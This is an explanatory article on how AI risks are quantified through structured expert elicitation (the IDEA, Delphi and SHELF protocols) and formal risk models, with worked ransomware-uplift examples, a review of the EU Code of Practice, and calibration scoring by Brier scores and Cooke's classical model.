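# Expert Elicitation and Formal Models in AI Risk Assessment

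## What are expert elicitation and formal risk models?

AI risk assessment estimates how likely AI systems are to cause a given harm and how large that harm would be. The harms range from fraud and cyberattacks to the release of an engineered pathogen or the loss of human control over a powerful system. Analysts use two main methods. In expert elicitation, also known as structured expert judgement, they follow a documented procedure to get estimates of probabilities or quantities from experts, along with the uncertainty in those estimates. In formal risk modelling, they write down an explicit mathematical structure and use it to compute a risk estimate from stated inputs. Studies often combine the two methods, because most models of AI risk take their key inputs from experts.

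### Risk as three questions

Recent work on AI still relies on a definition from the early 1980s. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, how bad is it? One set of answers makes a triplet: a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and its damage $x_i$. The risk is the whole list of triplets:

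$$R=\{(s_i,\,p_i,\,x_i)\},\quad i=1,2,\dots,N$$

Engineers often use a shorter formula. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page of an engineering textbook, defines risk as the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences, measured in euros per year when the damage is money. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading. A one-in-ten yearly chance of losing $10 million and a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of losing $100 billion both come to $1 million a year, yet a large company could cover the smaller loss from its budget and would not survive the larger one.

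They proposed keeping the list and turning it into a curve by sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities, starting from the worst. For each level of damage, the curve shows the chance of suffering at least that much. For example, "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage next year" is one point on such a curve.

No list of scenarios is ever complete, as critics of an early study of nuclear reactor safety pointed out. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and added a category called "other" for every scenario the analysts had not thought of. This category also needs a probability, and the only evidence always available is that nothing in it has happened yet. That evidence is of some use for a reactor design with a long operating record, but of very little use for an AI system released last month.

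### Randomness and ignorance

The word "probability" covers two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a stranger offers a bet on a coin toss, and only the stranger knows whether the coin is fair. Uncertainty about how the coin will land is randomness (aleatory uncertainty), while uncertainty about whether it is fair is ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). Ten thousand tosses would remove nearly all of the ignorance, since they would establish the coin's long-run share of heads to within about one percentage point, but the result of the next toss would still depend on chance.

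Kaplan and Garrick gave each idea its own word. A frequency is what a long run of trials would show; a probability is a measure of somebody's state of knowledge. A person who does not know the coin's frequency of heads, $\phi$, can still draw a curve $p(\phi)$ showing how plausible each value is. The chance of heads on the next toss is then the average frequency, weighted by that curve:

$$P(\text{heads})=\int_0^1 \phi\,p(\phi)\,d\phi$$

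Someone who has tested the coin and found it fair will answer 50%, and so will someone with no idea which way it leans. The tester's curve has a spike at 50%, while the other person's is flat. Over 10,000 tosses, the tester expects very nearly 5,000 heads, but the other person shouldn't be surprised by 1,000 or 9,000. A careful elicitation therefore asks for a range as well as a best guess.

Kaplan and Garrick argued that when data are insufficient, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability." Their argument was general, but it answers the objection people sometimes make that nobody can put probabilities on AI risks because the data are missing. They defined such probabilities by comparison with a lottery. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of a thousand. This gives an expert's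 number a clear meaning, though the number can still be wrong. They also held that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same probabilities. That may be true of ideal reasoners, but real experts can read the same briefing and still disagree, and expert elicitation procedures exist largely to deal with such disagreement.

### One question, three ways to answer it

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. How much damage will AI-assisted ransomware do next year?

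The question is too vague to answer because it could mean all the damage done by attackers who use AI, or only the extra damage that AI causes. Damage by a gang that would have succeeded without AI counts only toward the first total. Analysts therefore separate the baseline (the risk without AI assistance) from the uplift (the increase that AI assistance causes). We will assume the question is about uplift.

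One option is to ask experts for the total directly. An analyst defines the quantity, asks a dozen ransomware investigators to estimate it, and records answers such as "$2 billion, and I'm 90% sure it lies between $300 million and $15 billion" (these figures are invented). This is called a holistic estimate because the expert judges the total risk as a whole, and nobody computes it from separate parts. It is quick and can draw on knowledge the expert has never written down, but it doesn't show how the expert reached $2 billion.

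The analyst can instead break the damage into risk factors, the separate inputs of a model, and ask experts about each. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this in nine models of cyberattack for the organisation SaferAI, using four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. In an invented example, 100 gangs without AI make 200 attempts each, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage, for a total of $400 million. With AI, 120 gangs make 300 attempts each and 1.5% succeed, with the damage per success unchanged. The total rises to $1.08 billion, an uplift of $680 million. The damage nearly triples even though no single factor rises by more than half, because the increases multiply, as do any errors in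 the estimates.

If good enough records existed, the analyst could fit a model to data. Suppose there were ten years of insurance claims and police reports, each with the size of the loss and a reliable note of whether the attackers used AI. The analyst could fit one distribution to the number of attacks per year and another to the losses, then project both forward. No expert would have to guess at a success rate, but someone would still have to choose the records and the shape of the distributions, and decide whether next year will resemble the last ten.

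Real projects mix these approaches. For example, analysts can use threat intelligence and past cases to estimate the baseline for ordinary ransomware, then ask experts to estimate the uplift from AI, which past cases don't cover.

### Why the data are scarce

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) found little data, as of December 2025, on realised harm directly attributable to AI systems. They judged incident reports too rare for solid statistics. Biological weapons were a partial exception, because the lack of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper limit on how common such attacks can be.

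Part of the trouble is attribution, because a company that finds its files locked usually cannot tell whether a language model helped the attacker write the code or the phishing email. Another part is access. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that outside researchers often cannot examine a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Even the developers lack a blueprint, because they train these systems on data instead of assembling them from parts they understand. Good behaviour in a laboratory test is therefore weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

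AI systems also change quickly. They are replaced before anyone has finished gathering data on them, and data on last year's systems may be of little use in assessing this year's.

Both papers come from SaferAI, which is developing a method designed for this shortage of data, so an independent survey of the available data would be stronger evidence. But the problems of attribution and turnover are easy to see without relying on SaferAI. The shortage of reports should ease as incidents accumulate, and the methodology paper allows for adding incident data to the models when that happens.

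### Why a capability score does not measure harm

AI developers routinely publish benchmark scores, which are results on standard sets of tasks. Several also have safety frameworks that require extra safeguards when a model scores high enough on a dangerous skill. These scores do not directly measure risk.

Touzet and colleagues argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. Their argument relies on Kaplan and Garrick's earlier distinction between a hazard, a source of danger, and a risk, which includes the chance that the danger leads to actual loss. For example, the ocean is the same hazard for everyone who crosses it, but the risk is large in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner.

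If a new model solves twice as many hacking exercises as its predecessor, ransomware damage might still stay the same, either because gangs already had enough malware and struggled only to get into networks, or because defenders used the same model to find and fix vulnerabilities first. Damage might also far more than double, if the model removes the one step at which amateurs used to fail. The score alone doesn't show which of these will happen, because it contains no information about attackers, targets or defences. It is also in the wrong units, since a percentage of exercises solved is neither an amount of money nor a probability of losing it. And once the leading systems all score close to 100%, the test no longer shows further gains in ability.

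Capability tests are cheap, and anyone can rerun the same test on each new system. Uplift studies, which compare how people perform a task with and without AI, measure something closer to the harm, but they take much more effort and go out of date with the model they tested. As a compromise, SaferAI uses the benchmark score as a risk indicator, a measurable quantity used to estimate the value of a risk factor. For example, an expert might estimate how likely an intrusion is to succeed if the attackers' model can solve every exercise up to a certain difficulty. The score is measured, but the success rate inferred from it depends on the expert's judgement.

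### Who asks for risk estimates

Safety regulators in some industries set numerical limits on risk. Murray and colleagues' methodology paper gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The nuclear industry moved to quantitative risk assessment decades ago. The European Union has partly adopted this approach for AI through its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

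The Code, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories; xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter covers "systemic risks", the large-scale risks of the most advanced models, such as loss of control and help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

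The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commits signatories to a sequence of steps for each systemic risk. They first develop scenarios, gather background information (the suggested methods include expert panels and forecasts) and test the model. Measure 3.3 then requires them to model the risk, building on the scenarios and using methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", though it does not name any. Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

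That estimate need not be a number. Measure 3.4 allows a probability distribution or a range in euros, but also a label such as "moderate" or "critical". Measure 4.1, on deciding whether a risk is acceptable, generally calls for signatories to define tiers by the model's capabilities, and they may add risk estimates to the definition. A company can therefore follow the Code without writing down a single probability of harm, and can base its release decision mainly on the kind of capability score that Touzet and colleagues consider insufficient.

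One argument for this leniency is that people can mistake a poorly supported number for knowledge. Even Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures from their cyber models for decisions at this stage. But nobody can ever show that a rating of "moderate" was wrong. If a company instead predicts that damage will rise tenfold and the yearly figures barely move, a regulator can ask what happened.

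The Code goes further in two places. Companies must estimate when they expect to have a model that crosses into a higher tier, and may use surveys and aggregate forecasts to do so. When they judge a risk acceptable, they must also leave a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so applying the clause properly requires someone to track how accurate past assessments were.

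### What to compare

Three comparisons matter in choosing between a holistic estimate, a model with expert inputs and a model fitted to data.

Accuracy comes first, and it requires estimates to be both calibrated and informative. Estimates are calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and informative if their ranges are narrow enough to use. For example, a range of zero to ten trillion dollars for next year's ransomware damage will contain the true figure but is too wide to be useful.

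A model is also easier to check than a holistic estimate before the outcome is known. A critic can accept the model's number of gangs, reject its success rate and recompute the answer, but can dispute little in a holistic estimate except the total. Murray and colleagues give this advantage as a main reason for publishing detailed figures despite their uncertainty. But a reader who checks each input may never notice that the model leaves out a whole route to harm.

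The expert time required limits how much of this anyone can do. A holistic estimate may take an expert an afternoon. For SaferAI's cyber project, nine experts gave two rounds of estimates for just one of the nine risk models, and the team experimented with language models as stand-in experts for the rest. The extra work will be a burden for the Code's signatories, which must assess every systemic risk before each major release, and for the small pool of people who know both AI and the field at risk.

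## How is a structured elicitation run?

In a structured elicitation, analysts write a protocol before they ask any expert for a number. It specifies the wording of the questions, who will answer them, and what will happen when the experts disagree.

Most people who consult experts do so far more casually. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, the body that assesses medical treatments for the health service in England. Twenty-three submissions used expert estimates, for 173 inputs in total, but only four submissions gave specific detail on how the company had obtained the numbers.

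Experts who are asked casually for an estimate make the same mistakes as everybody else. They judge an event likely because they can easily recall or imagine it (availability bias). They start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little (anchoring). Their ranges are too narrow (overconfidence), and in meetings they tend to agree with the group (groupthink). Some also want a particular answer to be true (motivational bias). *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, gives detailed instructions for a procedure designed to reduce these errors step by step. IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The protocol grew out of Australian work on biosecurity, and SaferAI later used it for its models of cyberattack.

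### Writing the question

A usable question specifies the place, the period and the unit, and spells out what counts. "How much damage will AI-assisted ransomware do next year?" is too vague. It leaves open whether to count the baseline, and one expert might add up ransom payments while another includes lost business. Hemming and colleagues also prefer to ask for frequencies, because "of 1,000 attempts, how many will succeed?" leaves less room for misreading than "what is the probability of success?" They recommend that at least two specialists, ideally from outside the panel, read the draft questions.

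A further problem with uplift is that nobody will ever observe how much damage the same gangs would have done without AI. *Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making* recommends asking about observable quantities. An analyst following this advice would ask about something that could later be measured, such as total ransom payments, or the success rates of two groups in an experiment, one with AI and one without.

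AI Impacts' surveys of machine-learning researchers show how much forecasts can depend on a question's wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do this for every occupation. A job is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do all tasks can do all jobs, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The gap was wider in the 2022 survey, with 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

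It isn't clear which date to believe, if either. The people who got the occupation version had first answered questions about particular jobs, which may have made them think of work that is hard to automate. A larger sample would not have resolved the disagreement, since each date already came from a large group. If AI Impacts had asked only about tasks, it would not have found the disagreement at all. It is therefore worth asking about an important quantity in two ways and showing the experts any contradiction.

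### Choosing and briefing the experts

According to Hemming and colleagues, age, experience, publications and peers' recommendations are all poor predictors of who will estimate well, so a panel shouldn't be chosen by eminence alone. The best predictor is a person's record on similar questions, but analysts rarely have this in advance (the next section covers how to test for it). Hemming and colleagues therefore recruit anyone who knows enough to understand the questions, and try hard to make the group varied. They aim for 10 to 20 people, as studies find little gain beyond 6 to 12.

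A varied panel helps against availability bias, because people with different careers will recall different cases. On a ransomware panel, for example, an insurance claims handler has seen losses that an AI researcher has never heard of. Variety also dilutes motivational bias. A company that sells protection against AI-driven attacks has a reason to think such attacks will be common, so its employees should not make up half the panel.

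The team then holds a briefing to explain why it needs numbers and go through the questions. It may also set practice questions that will soon resolve, on topics such as the weather or stock prices. The experts agree not to discuss the questions with one another before the first round, though they may consult anyone else. Hemming and colleagues advise against giving the panel background data at this point, because experts can anchor even on irrelevant figures in a briefing pack and can't forget a number once they have seen it. Some first answers will be worse for lack of a basic statistic, but the discussion can correct them later.

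### Asking for a range before a best guess

Each expert now answers in private. To estimate a quantity under IDEA, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits.

The order of the questions matters because an expert who starts with a best guess tends to anchor on it and add a little on either side. Starting with the extremes makes the expert think about what could produce them. The word "plausible" discourages useless answers, such as a range of 0 to 100% for a probability. Experts usually have to state at least 50% confidence in their range, because a lower figure would mean they think the truth probably lies outside it, and they seldom mean that.

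Suppose an expert thinks AI will add between $1 billion and $5 billion to ransomware damage, with a best guess of $2 billion, and is 60% confident in the range. A colleague gives a similar range with 90% confidence. The analyst can't compare the two directly, so IDEA stretches or shrinks every range to the same level of confidence. With lowest value $L$, highest value $U$, best guess $B$, stated confidence $C$ and target confidence $S$, the new limits are:

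$$L'=B-(B-L)\,\frac{S}{C},\qquad U'=B+(U-B)\,\frac{S}{C}$$

At a target of 90%, the first expert's range grows by half on each side of the best guess and becomes $0.5 billion to $6.5 billion. This adjustment is crude. If the range had been slightly wider, the lower limit would have fallen below zero, and the analyst would have set it to zero. But the experts see the adjusted range and can change it in the next round.

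Hemming and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which experts were less overconfident when they chose their own level of confidence and the analyst converted it afterwards. This is a reason not to ask everyone for a 90% range from the start, even though that would seem simpler.

For a one-off event, such as a successful AI-assisted attack on a national power grid by 2028, IDEA omits the fourth question, because asking people how confident they are in their own degree of belief tends to confuse them. Experts give only a lowest, highest and best-guess probability.

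The experts should also write down their reasons and sources, because without these the next step has little to work with.

### Discussing and estimating again

The analyst sends the experts a chart of everyone's answers under codenames, and a facilitator asks about the differences. A typical question is what could make the true value much higher. This counters confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only evidence that fits what one already thinks. The discussion also reveals when two experts have interpreted the question differently. Each expert then gives a second estimate, again in private, so nobody has to side with the most outspoken expert or publicly admit to changing their mind. The analyst combines the second estimates, usually by averaging them.

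In an example from Hemming and colleagues, a panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, on the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the experts put it at 0.5 or lower. The other, codenamed LouLou, gave a figure so high that the panel's average was 10.16. After the discussion, LouLou and two others revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14.

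The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the first-round median was already 0.5 or lower and would have limited the effect of LouLou's outlying answer without any discussion. But a median ignores an outlier even when that person knows something the others don't, which the group can learn through discussion. The IDEA guide therefore says to remove an outlying answer only when it is clearly impossible.

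A structured elicitation takes two weeks to four months to prepare and two to six weeks to run, and it covers at most 20 to 30 questions. A developer could release a new AI model while the panel is still answering questions about the previous one.

### How much should the experts talk?

The RAND Corporation developed the classic Delphi method early in the Cold War to forecast how technology would change warfare. Experts fill in a questionnaire without talking to each other, see a summary of how their answers compare with the group's, and may revise them over several rounds. Anonymity protects against deference, since a junior analyst can contradict a famous professor without either of them knowing. The method's weakness is that an expert who sees only that most of the panel said 10% may move towards 10% for that reason alone.

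Delphi studies traditionally continue until the panel agrees, but there is no standard definition of agreement. Soares and colleagues found thresholds from 51% to 80% of respondents. In the European Food Safety Authority's version, experts give probability distributions over a fixed number of rounds and the analyst combines the final ones, so the panel doesn't have to agree.

The Sheffield method, known as SHELF, relies most on group agreement. Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed it at the University of Sheffield. A facilitator first works with each expert individually to turn their beliefs into a probability distribution. The expert might divide the possible values into intervals and assign a probability to each, or give the values at certain percentiles. The experts then meet, usually in the same room, to discuss their differences and agree on a single distribution for the group. In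 one study, experts on a blood cancer saw the survival curve from a short trial and estimated how many patients would still be alive years later. They answered alone, looked at each other's anonymised curves, and then agreed on a shared estimate.

Experts who still disagree after a long discussion can't honestly adopt the same beliefs, so under SHELF they judge what a rational impartial observer would conclude from listening to them. If half the experts estimate $1 billion and the other half $5 billion, and neither side has the better argument, the observer should give weight to both estimates. The experts can accept this as a fair summary without abandoning their own views.

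Much then depends on the facilitator, who has to keep the group from taking a confident speaker's view as the observer's. Soares and colleagues describe the role as one for someone with training and experience. According to the SHELF website, however, an untrained facilitator should be able to run a competent elicitation by following the documentation carefully.

IDEA is a middle ground between Delphi and SHELF, in which experts discuss the questions openly but do not try to reach consensus. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that adding one round of discussion to a standard Delphi makes the answers more accurate. That evidence comes from a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. IDEA's developers took part in the tournament, so independent tests would be useful, but few exist for any protocol. The health-care reference protocol found that existing guidelines often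 contradicted one another and that almost none of their recommendations had empirical support.

The case for keeping disagreement visible seems strong for AI risk, because experts on loss of control often disagree about how AI systems work at all, and a single agreed distribution would hide this from a regulator. SHELF is more attractive for narrow model inputs, such as the success rate of phishing emails, where a shared distribution is convenient and the experts are at least estimating the same quantity.

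### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries, run between September and November 2025. Of these, 214 completed every round. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the panels for individual risks ranged from 34 to 163 people. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Between rounds, they saw charts of the panel's answers, anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments.

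The experts estimated the probability of catastrophe from each of 24 AI risks under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. The experts' average probability in that scenario was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest average, 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. In the second scenario, which adds "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, only five risks stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%.

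The definition of catastrophe explains some of these startling numbers. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion in damage, or did intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. A hundred billion dollars is only roughly a thousandth of annual world output. One participant wrote that losses from discriminatory AI would be hard to keep below $20 billion a year. At that rate, they would reach the threshold in five years without any single disaster.

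The question was also vague in ways that IDEA's first step is meant to prevent. The published severity scale gives no time period for its dollar figures. It also has a gap between severe losses, which end at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which start at $100 billion, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had no level to choose. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the gap, which appeared when they raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot test. They also deliberately kept the description of pragmatic measures short, and accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

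The study's public page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports in its headline that 18 of the 24 domains "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes". In a footnote to the paper, however, Saeri and colleagues warn that the values "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes to the severity scale could push a risk across the 10% line. Nobody has shown that events these experts rate at 10% happen one time in ten.

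Readers also cannot calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe by multiplying the numbers as if the risks were independent. Eighteen independent risks of exactly 10% would imply an 85% chance that at least one occurs. But the risks overlap heavily (an AI-designed pathogen could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability), and several could occur together in the same bad few years. If the catastrophes all occurred together, the chance of at least one could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the largest single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this total, and they caution against inferring a high one from their results.

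The choice of experts may have pushed the figures up. The team invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's suggestion, and 163 of them completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through an open self-nomination form and professional networks. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than those who don't, and restricting each expert to their own specialities could add to this bias, since people often specialise in what worries them. Three rounds of feedback can't correct for the absence of people who never joined, and at the end the experts still differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe.

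The ranking is probably more useful than the percentages, because an expert who exaggerates every risk will still tend to put the larger ones above the smaller ones. However, the five highest average severity scores here lie between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, too close to rank with confidence.

### When a developer surveys its own staff

AI companies can also use their own employees as a panel. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the document that reports the model's safety tests), Anthropic assessed whether the model could do the job of one of its entry-level researchers. The company's safety policy set this threshold to identify AI that could greatly speed up AI research. The model had reached the top of most automated tests, so Anthropic relied primarily on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement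 for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tooling.

That count came after a follow-up. Five of the 16 had first given answers suggesting that a replacement was already possible or might soon be. Some of these answers conflicted with what the same people had said elsewhere in the survey, so Anthropic contacted all five. It found that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

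IDEA recommends clarifying the question and letting people revise their answers, and 16 is a reasonable size for a panel. The staff also knew the model and the job far better than most outsiders could. But in IDEA everyone estimates again, while Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers pointed towards the threshold. Some of the other 11 may have misunderstood the threshold too, perhaps by imagining a harder one. The five also had to explain themselves to their employer, which had a commercial interest in the answer, without the protection of a private second estimate.

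The employees' estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. The spread could reflect real differences between jobs or different ideas of what "productivity" means, and a discussion round would help to separate the two. Once all 16 had agreed on what the threshold meant, asking them to answer again anonymously would have taken little effort. The panel could also have included a few outside researchers, who would have had less at stake in the result.

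## How is an expert's calibration measured?

An expert's probabilities can be wrong even when they come from a careful protocol. Measuring her calibration requires comparing many of her forecasts, not just one, with what happened. If she gives a ransomware attack on a hospital a 70% chance and no attack comes, she may still have been right that one was likely.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A good forecaster must also be informative, which for yes-or-no events means giving probabilities close to 0% or 100% when the evidence supports them. For quantities, a narrower range is more informative but also more likely to miss the true value.

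### Scoring yes-or-no forecasts

The Brier score is the usual measure for events that either happen or don't. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Suppose an expert believes that an event has a 70% chance:

- If she says 70%, she can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.
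- If she exaggerates and says 90%, she can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse.

An expert gets her best expected score only by reporting the probability she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

The Brier score mixes calibration with informativeness, however. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, imagine two forecasters who each make 1,000 forecasts of rain, spread evenly over ten levels from 5% to 95%. One is perfectly calibrated. The other is badly calibrated: it rains on only 1% of the days to which he gives any probability below 50%, and on 99% of the rest. Yet his Brier score is about 0.09, while the calibrated forecaster's is 0.17. (Nane and Cooke use a version of the score that is twice as large.)

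The badly calibrated forecaster deserves the better score because he is far better at telling wet days from dry ones, and anyone deciding about an umbrella should prefer him. But a risk model uses the probability itself. If he supplies 45% for something that happens 1% of the time, the estimated risk will be 45 times too high. Analysts who put experts' numbers into models therefore need to measure calibration separately.

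### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, which measures how well calibrated experts are when they estimate quantities. It relies on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts do not. Cooke sets out the scoring in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, where he calls calibration "statistical accuracy".

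For each seed question, an expert gives three values. She thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the lowest value, 50% below the middle one (her median) and 95% below the highest. For example, she might answer 200, 500 and 1,200 when asked how many ransomware attacks a police force recorded last year. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, and if she is calibrated, the true answer will fall in them with probabilities $p=(0.05,\,0.45,\,0.45,\,0.05)$.

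Once the answers to all $N$ seed questions are in, the analyst counts how many fell in each bin and converts the counts to shares, $s$. The relative entropy measures the gap between these shares and the expected ones:

$$I(s,p)=\sum_{i=1}^{4}s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

It is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. Even a perfectly calibrated expert will rarely match exactly, just as ten tosses of a fair coin often give six heads. The calibration score is therefore the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly:

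$$C=P\left(\chi^2_3\ge 2N\,I(s,p)\right)$$

Here $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable that approximates how large $2N\,I(s,p)$ would be by chance alone. It has three degrees of freedom because the four shares must add up to one, so only three can vary freely.

Suppose two experts, Ana and Ben, each answer ten seed questions:

| | Below the 5% value | 5% value to median | Median to 95% value | Above the 95% value | Calibration score |
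|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Ana's $I(s,p)$ is about 0.044, which, multiplied by $2N=20$, gives 0.89. A calibrated expert would do at least this badly 83% of the time. Ben's 90% ranges missed the truth on six of the ten questions. His $I(s,p)$ is 0.75, which gives 15.0, and a calibrated expert would do at least this badly only about once in 500 attempts.

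Using four bins also reveals bias. An expert whose ranges contain nine of the ten true values scores only about 0.06 if her medians are too high on nine of the ten questions (counts of 1, 8, 1 and 0).

A perfectly calibrated expert is equally likely to get any score between 0 and 1, as Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) point out in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. Ana's 0.83 is therefore no reason to prefer her to a colleague with 0.5. Her ranges missed twice as often as they should have, but ten questions are too few to rule out bad luck. If she kept the same proportions over 100 questions, her score would fall to 0.03. Nane and Cooke add that the chi-squared approximation is not very good with so few questions, and that the test can detect only large differences between experts.

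Ben could also improve his score by giving absurdly wide ranges. If they caught all ten true values, with five on each side of his medians, he would score 0.55. The classical model therefore has a second score, for information. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and typically extends it by 10% at each end. If $r_k$ is the fraction of this interval that an expert's bin $k$ covers, the information score for the question is:

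$$\sum_{k=1}^{4}p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

The analyst then averages the scores across the questions. On an interval from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 40 and 60 scores 0.56, while one who answers 30, 40 and 50 scores 1.15. Halving the width of the range roughly doubles the score here, whether or not the range contains the true value.

An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the panel's combined distribution the best score on the seed questions. If Ana scores 0.56 for information and Ben 1.15, their products are 0.46 and 0.002, so Ana gets more than 99% of the weight even without a cut-off. Cooke designed the weights so that narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration, and information mainly separates experts who are about equally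 calibrated. The next section discusses whether these weights beat a simple average.

### How often are experts overconfident?

Ben's result is more typical than Ana's. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) reviewed 49 studies since 2006, in which 530 experts answered seed questions from their own fields. Only 140 (26%) had a calibration score above the conventional threshold of 0.05. If all 530 had been calibrated, about 95% would have passed. Most panels still had one or two members who passed, and the best and worst scores in a panel usually differed by a factor of at least 10,000.

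A low score does not show which way an expert erred, but the experts in these studies tended to give ranges that were too narrow. Nane and Cooke looked at where the true values fell in 6,761 of the experts' distributions and found them concentrated at the extremes.

Knowing more about a subject does not seem to reduce overconfidence. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, report that people's 90% ranges typically contain the truth about half the time. They asked IT professionals and University of California, San Diego students about both the IT industry and the university, so that each group was expert on one subject and new to the other. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but must also have been narrower, because otherwise they would have contained it more often.

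The 26% figure may make experts look worse than they are. Cooke's formula treats the seed questions as independent, but their answers often share a cause. If eight questions ask about terrorist attacks in eight regions in the same year, one global surge will push all eight answers the same way, and a calibrated expert who did not foresee it will appear to have made eight separate mistakes. In simulations reported in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026), up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts failed a test that only 5% should fail.

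Calleo then reanalysed three real panels. In one, on political violence, the 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. All 15 experts had originally scored below 0.001, and after the correction only one came close to 0.05. The size of the correction depends on assumptions about how the questions are related, but the correction did not reverse the overall verdict on any of the three.

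### What training changes

Alpert and Raiffa tried to train people to assess probabilities in the 1960s. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes their finding that ranges that should have contained half of the true values contained only a third. Alpert and Raiffa did not think it was enough to tell people to "spread out your ranges", because the size of the error varied so much between people and between questions. The same advice would leave some people overconfident and make others' ranges needlessly wide.

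The error also depends on the confidence level the analyst asks for. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Budescu and Du, 2007) found that 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges about right and 50% ranges too wide. Alpert and Raiffa found the opposite for 50% ranges, so an analyst can't safely correct everyone's ranges by one fixed factor.

Changing how the question is asked has had a more measurable effect. Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a test of the four-step question format that IDEA uses. In that test, 80% confidence ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, which is still overconfident but substantially less so than in previous studies.

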